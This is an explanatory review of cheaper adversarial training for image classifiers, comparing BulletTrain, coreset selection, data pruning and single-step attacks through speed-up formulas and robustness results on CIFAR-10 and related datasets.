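In a 2019 checklist summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to use varied attacks, adapt them to the defence and verify that they have converged. GAIRAT shows why convergence is not enough. Its paper reports that PGD had converged with more steps, but the attack was still optimising a poor objective. For a reweighting method, an adapted attack should try several logit scales and target each wrong class separately.

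Researchers should test both the new model and its baseline with at least AutoAttack. Its random-search component needs no gradients, so a result under AutoAttack is unlikely to come from hidden gradients, according to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). That paper also tests budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, which can reveal whether a method helps at only one attack strength. When researchers use several attacks, they should count an image as robust only if it withstands all of them, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) does. If two attacks each fool the model on 45 of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same for both, robust accuracy is 40%, not 55%.

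A gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy doesn't by itself show that a method has failed. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a fast training method without reweighting scored 51.31% under PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The more important test is whether a method's improvement over the baseline holds under AutoAttack. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), for example, a larger training budget raised the accuracy of ReBAT, another adversarial training method, by 1.0 point under PGD but by only 0.2 under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

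Researchers should compare methods at similar clean accuracy, over several runs, and use separate data and a strong attack to choose which saved model to test. GAIRAT's best models were those with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD, a criterion that favours models that resist that particular attack. A claim about boundary examples also needs a random control that treats misclassified images the same way.

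## What follows for training robust models cheaply

GAIRAT and MAIL attack every image before weighting it, so they don't reduce the computation needed for training. A method that does has to attack fewer images, use fewer attack steps or train on less data. If examples near the decision boundary matter most, a method that chooses images carefully should lose little robustness by doing this. But choosing images also takes computation, and the gain over choosing at random has to justify it.

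### Where the computation goes

Adversarial training with K attack steps takes K + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes per image, and attacking only a share ρ of the images lowers the average to ρK + 1. The speed-up is therefore

$$\frac{K+1}{\rho K+1}$$

If training uses K attack steps on only a share ρ of the images, the speed-up over attacking every image is (K + 1)/(1 + ρK). For ten steps and a quarter of the images, that is 11/3.5, or about 3.1. The speed-up can't exceed K + 1, however small the share, because every image still needs an update. Removing the unattacked images from training saves their updates too, which raises the speed-up to 1/ρ.

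Some methods first rank the images with an ordinary network, as EasyCore and Losch and colleagues do. If that network trains for as many passes over the data as the robust one, the ranking adds one more pair of passes per image. With ten attack steps, the speed-ups are:

| Share of images attacked | Others unaltered, no ranking | Others removed, no ranking | Others unaltered, with ranking | Others removed, with ranking |
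|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 10.0 | 3.7 | 5.2 |

### Predicted and measured savings

Ye and colleagues ran ten-step attacks on a quarter of each CIFAR-10 batch, so the formula predicts a speed-up of 3.1. Training took 198.53 minutes, compared with 255.62 for full adversarial training, a speed-up of only 1.29. This is a 22% reduction in time, although they call it nearly twofold.

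Their loss function explains a little of the difference. It uses both the attacked quarter and the whole unaltered batch, so each update takes 1.25 pairs of forward and backward passes instead of one. This lowers the predicted speed-up to 11/3.75, or about 2.9. Measuring the margins may take another forward pass.

Work that doesn't depend on the number of attacked images, such as loading data and testing the model, could explain more. Suppose this fixed work takes a minutes over all of training, and each pair of passes per image takes u minutes. Then a + 11u = 255.62 and a + 3.75u = 198.53, so u is about 7.9 and a is about 169. Fixed work would have to take two-thirds of the time for full adversarial training, which seems too much. Graphics processors are also less efficient on small batches, so attacking a quarter of a batch can take much more than a quarter of the time needed to attack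 all of it. Ye and colleagues don't break down their times, so it is unclear how much each cause contributes.

Hua and colleagues use a fuller formula for BulletTrain, which gives each of its three groups a different number of steps:

$$\frac{N+1}{F_B N_B+F_R N_R+F_O N_O+1}$$

N is the number of steps in ordinary adversarial training. The subscripts B, R and O stand for boundary, robust and outlier examples. F with a subscript is that group's share of the data, and N with a subscript is its number of steps. In the main run with TRADES, the shares were 0.28, 0.54 and 0.18, and the steps were 10, 2 and 0. The denominator is 2.8 + 1.08 + 0 + 1 = 4.88, which gives a speed-up of 2.3. The measured speed-up was 2.2, from a baseline of 44.78 hours.

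BulletTrain saves 6.12 pairs of passes per image. Using two steps instead of ten on the robust group saves 4.32, and leaving outliers unperturbed saves the other 1.8. As the attacks take less time, fixed work takes up a larger share of training time, so the measured speed-up falls further below the predicted one. With no steps on robust examples, the predicted speed-up was 3.0 and the measured one was 2.7. With three steps on boundary examples and two on robust ones, the predicted speed-up was 3.7 and the measured one was 3.0.

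The same amount of computation would allow about four steps on every image. Hua and colleagues tested a fast training method with four steps. It was also 2.2 times as fast as the baseline, but it was 2.4 points less robust than BulletTrain. Ordinary TRADES with four steps would be a fairer comparison, since the fast method differs from TRADES in more than the number of steps.

### BulletTrain under AutoAttack

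The original tests of BulletTrain used only PGD. *Less is More* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reran BulletTrain with a ResNet-18 and tested it with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 82.73% | 49.06% | – |
| TRADES with BulletTrain, CIFAR-10 | 84.60% | 47.93% | 2.2 |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 80.96% | 46.94% | – |
| MART with BulletTrain, CIFAR-10 | 85.29% | 43.77% | 1.7 |
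| TRADES, CIFAR-100 | 55.85% | 23.39% | – |
| TRADES with BulletTrain, CIFAR-100 | 59.43% | 23.85% | 2.2 |

With TRADES, the saving held up, and robust accuracy fell by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and not at all on CIFAR-100. With MART, BulletTrain lost 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, whereas Hua and colleagues had reported a gain. BulletTrain also lost 2 points under PGD in the new runs, so AutoAttack doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

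The losses were larger against stronger perturbations. Under PGD with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size, BulletTrain lost 3.4 points with TRADES and 6.2 with MART. This may be because it attacks an image less precisely once the image seems robust at 8/255, so training does less to increase the margin beyond that distance.

### Image corruptions and language models

Training against common corruptions allows a different saving in computation. AugMix, the method that Hua and colleagues accelerated, creates two altered copies of each image and penalises differences between the model's outputs on the copies and the original. This takes three times the computation of ordinary training. If only a share s of the images gets the extra copies, the multiple falls from 3 to 1 + 2s. With copies for 35% of the images, training is therefore 3/1.7, or about 1.8, times as fast as with full AugMix.

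Measured training time fell from 1.82 hours to 1.08 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.84 to 1.10 on CIFAR-100, a speed-up of about 1.7 times in both cases. Accuracy on corrupted images stayed about the same on CIFAR-10 and fell from 64.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 60.2% when no image received the extra loss term. AugMix creates its copies in a single pass and has no attack steps to cut, so choosing fewer images is one of the few ways to save computation.

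Choosing training examples can take even more computation for language models. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* generates and scores 1,000 prompts for each type of harmful request to find the best 16, so a shorter training run may not save computation overall.

### Choosing images that represent the whole dataset

A subset doesn't have to consist of boundary examples to be useful. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, look for a coreset, a small weighted subset that affects training in nearly the same way as the full dataset. They choose the subset S and its weights γ to minimise

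$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in V} g_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\, g_j\Big\|$$

Here V is the full training set, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on the attacked copy of image i with respect to the network's parameters. This gradient determines how the image would change the network. If the difference is zero, an update on the subset is the same as an update on V.

In an invented example with two parameters, two images have the gradient (3, 0) and two have (0, 1), so the full gradient is (6, 2). Choosing the two images with the largest gradients gives (6, 0), which leaves out the second direction. Choosing one image of each kind, each with a weight of 2, gives (6, 2). The objective therefore favours images that represent different groups, which is consistent with the diversity view. Choosing images far from the boundary does little to meet the objective, because their gradients are close to zero.

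Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that if the training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, the lowest loss reached after T updates exceeds the minimum by at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus a term proportional to the average matching error. Networks don't have convex losses, so the proof supports the choice of objective but doesn't guarantee the result.

Finding the best subset exactly is intractable, so Dolatabadi and colleagues use two existing approximations, CRAIG and GradMatch, which build the subset step by step. The researchers start training with the full dataset and use gradients from the last layer only. Each selection requires attacking all the images, so they repeat it only every few passes. On one network, selecting after every pass instead of every ten lowered the speed-up from about 2.0 times to 1.8.

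To save more time, the method chooses whole batches instead of single images. If the batches are random, each contains a mix of easy, hard and boundary images, so the chosen half of the data may not differ much from a random half. In TRADES training on CIFAR-10, GradMatch had lower robust error than random selection at every subset size, but Dolatabadi and colleagues show this only as curves.

### Fewer images or fewer passes

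A simpler way to halve the computation is to train for half as long. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this with a large network, standard adversarial training and attacks similar to those in training:

| Data from CIFAR-10 | Number of passes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | Normal | 86.25% | 45.49% | 2,713 |
| Half, chosen by GradMatch | Normal | 83.47% | 42.16% | 1,364 |
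| Full dataset | Halved | 86.79% | 48.86% | 1,024 |
| Half, chosen by GradMatch | Halved | 84.28% | 48.98% | 523 |

Training on the full dataset for half the normal number of passes took less time than training on the coreset for the normal number, and the resulting model was 6.7 points more robust. Robust overfitting probably explains the difference in robustness, since the longer runs may have continued well past the point of highest robust accuracy. Training time fell by more than half when the number of passes was halved, so the two pairs of runs may also have differed in another way, such as the hardware.

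After the number of passes had been halved, using the coreset roughly halved training time again without reducing robust accuracy, though clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. On a smaller network, it raised robust accuracy under standard adversarial training from 41.39% to 45.23%. This gain may also come from less overfitting, because a model that trains on half the data makes half as many updates. Training on a random half of the data would test that explanation well.

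In another experiment, Dolatabadi and colleagues left the images outside the coreset unperturbed instead of removing them from training. With GradMatch, this raised clean accuracy from 80.67% to 84.31% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.23% to 40.05%. Training time increased only from 148 to 153 minutes. The unperturbed images may have led the network to rely more on non-robust features, which could also explain why leaving misclassified images unperturbed does harm.

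### Pruning by loss or gradients

Other researchers have used more direct rules to prune the data, removing images permanently or for part of training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) removed images once, at the third pass, and then continued single-step adversarial training. Their main rule removes equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss images. They compared it with random removal, using 30 runs of each.

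Li and colleagues tested two rules that choose a new subset every 20 passes. Adv-GRAD-MATCH matches gradients much as the coreset method does. Adv-GLISTER chooses images that should most reduce the model's loss on attacked validation images, which are held out from training.

The following results are all for CIFAR-10 and networks of similar size. Each change in robust accuracy is relative to the same study's run on the full dataset.

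| Selection rule | Share kept | Speed-up | Change in robust accuracy | Attack | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradMatch, Dolatabadi and colleagues | 50% | 1.9 | −2.7 points | Similar to training attack | Yes, less robust |
| High and low losses removed, Kaufmann and colleagues | 40% | 1.8 | −19.3 points | AutoAttack | Yes, 8.2 points more robust |
| Random, Kaufmann and colleagues | 40% | 1.9 | −11.1 points | AutoAttack | – |
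| Adv-GRAD-MATCH, Li and colleagues | 30% | 3.0 | −6.9 points | AutoAttack | No |
| Adv-GLISTER, Li and colleagues | 30% | 3.4 | −7.5 points | AutoAttack | No |

Kaufmann and colleagues' loss rule did much worse than random selection. Even with 80% of the images, random selection gave robust accuracy 1.8 points higher. When they removed images from only one end of the loss range, removing those with the lowest losses reduced robust accuracy the most. Removing those with the highest losses reduced it only slightly more than random removal did.

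This result counts against a simple version of the boundary hypothesis, in which confidently classified images are unnecessary. A network may still need these images to learn what each class normally looks like, even if training doesn't need to include attacks on them at every update. Removing them also makes mislabelled and atypical images a larger share of the data, which may be the main cause of the damage.

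On MNIST, the order was reversed. Training on the 40% of images chosen by the loss rule gave 70.11% robust accuracy, compared with 65.50% for a random 40% and 70.05% for the full dataset. But the standard deviation between runs was more than 7 points for both the loss rule and the full dataset, so the 0.06-point difference between them is too small to be meaningful. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MNIST is easier to prune because its classes are denser and farther apart.

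Li and colleagues mention this success of random selection as a reason to doubt loss-based pruning, but they don't compare their rules with random selection. They also don't compare 100 passes over 30% of the data with a full-dataset run that takes the same time, which would be about 33 passes for Adv-GRAD-MATCH. Doubling the passes over the subset raised Adv-GRAD-MATCH's accuracy under AutoAttack to 43.63%. Based on the speed-up they report, this took about as long as 73 passes over the full dataset, yet the model was 5.4 points less robust than one trained for 100 full passes.

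Combining pruning with BulletTrain increased the training speed-up on CIFAR-10 to as much as 5.7 times, with 40.77% accuracy under AutoAttack. Using both methods can therefore shorten training more than using either alone, but it can also reduce robustness more.

### Scoring only some of the images

Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, try to reduce the computation needed to choose which training examples to keep. They start with dynamic uncertainty, a score for how much the model's probability for the correct class varies over ten successive passes. Images with the highest scores stay in the training set. Images that the model always gets right or always gets wrong have low scores, so the rule may remove both robust examples and outliers, which would be consistent with the boundary hypothesis.

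Computing such scores normally requires training on all the images first. In ordinary training on ImageNet, scoring the images and then training on half of them took longer than training once on the full dataset. To avoid this, Schmidt and colleagues train a scoring model on a small random subset. They estimate each remaining image's score by averaging the scores of the most similar images in that subset, giving more weight to closer matches.

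In adversarial training on 75% of CIFAR-10, choosing examples by their estimated scores gave 50.39% robust accuracy, compared with 47.95% for choosing at random and 52.26% for using the original scores. Clean accuracy also improved slightly. This is good evidence that choosing examples by score can beat choosing them at random, although the advantage comes from how variable the predictions are, which is only indirectly related to distance from the boundary.

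The advantage was much smaller on two million generated images. Training on half of them gave 63.56% robust accuracy when the half was chosen by estimated scores and 63.13% when it was chosen at random, while clean accuracy fell from 90.86% to 90.50%. Estimating the scores added less than 6% to the computation. Calculating them for all the images would have required a full adversarial training run, which the researchers considered too much computation. A random half of such a large dataset may already contain enough examples of every useful kind, so selection would add little.

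Some selection rules remove the sensitive images that should matter most under the boundary hypothesis. *Q-TART* (Ganesh, Yasaei Sekeh and Corso, 2022) adds random noise to each image and removes those whose internal features change most. The paper reports over 1.3% more robustness and up to 17.9% less training time when this is combined with existing adversarial training methods. But it lists at most 125 removed images in those runs, and removing 125 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images should save only about 0.25% of the time. The paper compares this method with random removal only on clean accuracy, so that comparison doesn't show whether removing sensitive images made the models more robust.

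*Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* does the opposite and also reports gains. Conflicting rules for choosing images can therefore both seem to work when neither comparison isolates the effect of that choice.

### Single-step attacks as a rival saving

Single-step training reduces the computation for every image instead of selecting which images to attack. It usually starts from a random point within the perturbation budget and takes one large step in the direction that raises the loss. Each image needs two pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with 11 in ten-step training, so the predicted speed-up is 5.5 times. A selection method that uses ten-step attacks would have to attack only a tenth of the images, and leave the rest unaltered, to save as much.

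Single-step training on the full dataset can give good results. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Dolatabadi and colleagues reached 47.54% robust accuracy this way in 31 minutes. Their multi-step coreset run with GradMatch took 148 minutes and reached 45.23%. These figures come from separate experiments and other settings may have differed, but single-step training is clearly a serious alternative to multi-step coreset training.

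The main problem with single-step adversarial training is catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero during training. The usual explanation is that a single step relies on the loss continuing to rise in a straight line. The network can learn to make the endpoint of that step harmless while remaining vulnerable to other points within the perturbation budget. The single-step examples then have low loss but are no longer useful attacks for training.

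When Hua and colleagues combined single-step attacks with TRADES and with MART, clean accuracy was about 94%, but robust accuracy was only 4.48% with TRADES and 0.20% with MART. Adding GradAlign, which is meant to prevent this failure, did not help in their tests, although it has worked with standard adversarial training. Regularly testing the model with PGD on a small set of held-out images would reveal a collapse with little extra computation, but it would not recover the time already used on the failed run.

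Standard single-step attacks also suit only perturbations with a separate limit for each pixel value, whereas selecting training examples works with other kinds of attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues applied their coreset method to perceptual adversarial training, which limits how much an attack can change an image's appearance, as measured by a neural network. Training on 40% of CIFAR-10 took 787 minutes, compared with 1,683 for the full dataset. Clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points, and average accuracy against attacks not used in training fell by 1.9 points.

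With single-step attacks (K = 1), choosing which images to perturb can at most halve training time. Perturbing only a quarter of the images gives a speed-up of 2/1.25, or 1.6. Removing images from the training set can save more. When Dolatabadi and colleagues used a 50% coreset with single-step training, the time fell from 31 to 16 minutes and robust accuracy stayed about the same, but clean accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

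### What each view recommends

If the boundary hypothesis is right, training should regroup the images as the model changes and reserve the most precise attacks for those near the boundary. BulletTrain does this without a separate ranking run, and its results with TRADES are the best practical evidence for the hypothesis. But its experiments still need a control that assigns the same numbers of ten-step, two-step and zero-step attacks to images at random.

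If the hardest examples do harm, the recommendation is to remove them or soften their labels, but this saves little computation. Removing a fifth of the images from the start would speed up training by a factor of at most 1.25. Lee and colleagues removed them only for the last 20 of 110 passes, which would save less than 4% of the computation. Softening labels saves none. EasyCore removes much more of the data but requires an additional run to rank the examples.

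The diversity view implies that training should attack a random subset of the images and leave the rest unaltered. Losch and colleagues used seven-step attacks, so attacking half the images should be about 1.8 times as fast as attacking them all. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, this lowered robust accuracy by 2.7 points. Attacking 30% should be about 2.6 times as fast, with a loss of nearly 6 points.

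A random subset is the baseline to beat because it needs no scores or extra network and can't become outdated as the model changes. It also tends to preserve the proportions of classes and of unusual images, which a selection rule can accidentally distort.

A comparison between ranked and random subsets should include the computation spent on ranking. With ten-step attacks, a separate ranking run takes as much computation as attacking another 10% of the images, so 25% chosen by ranking should be compared with 35% chosen at random. In Losch and colleagues' experiment, going from 20% to 30% of the images added 4.2 points of robust accuracy. A ranking that improved on an equally large random subset by only a point or two would have been a poor use of computation there.
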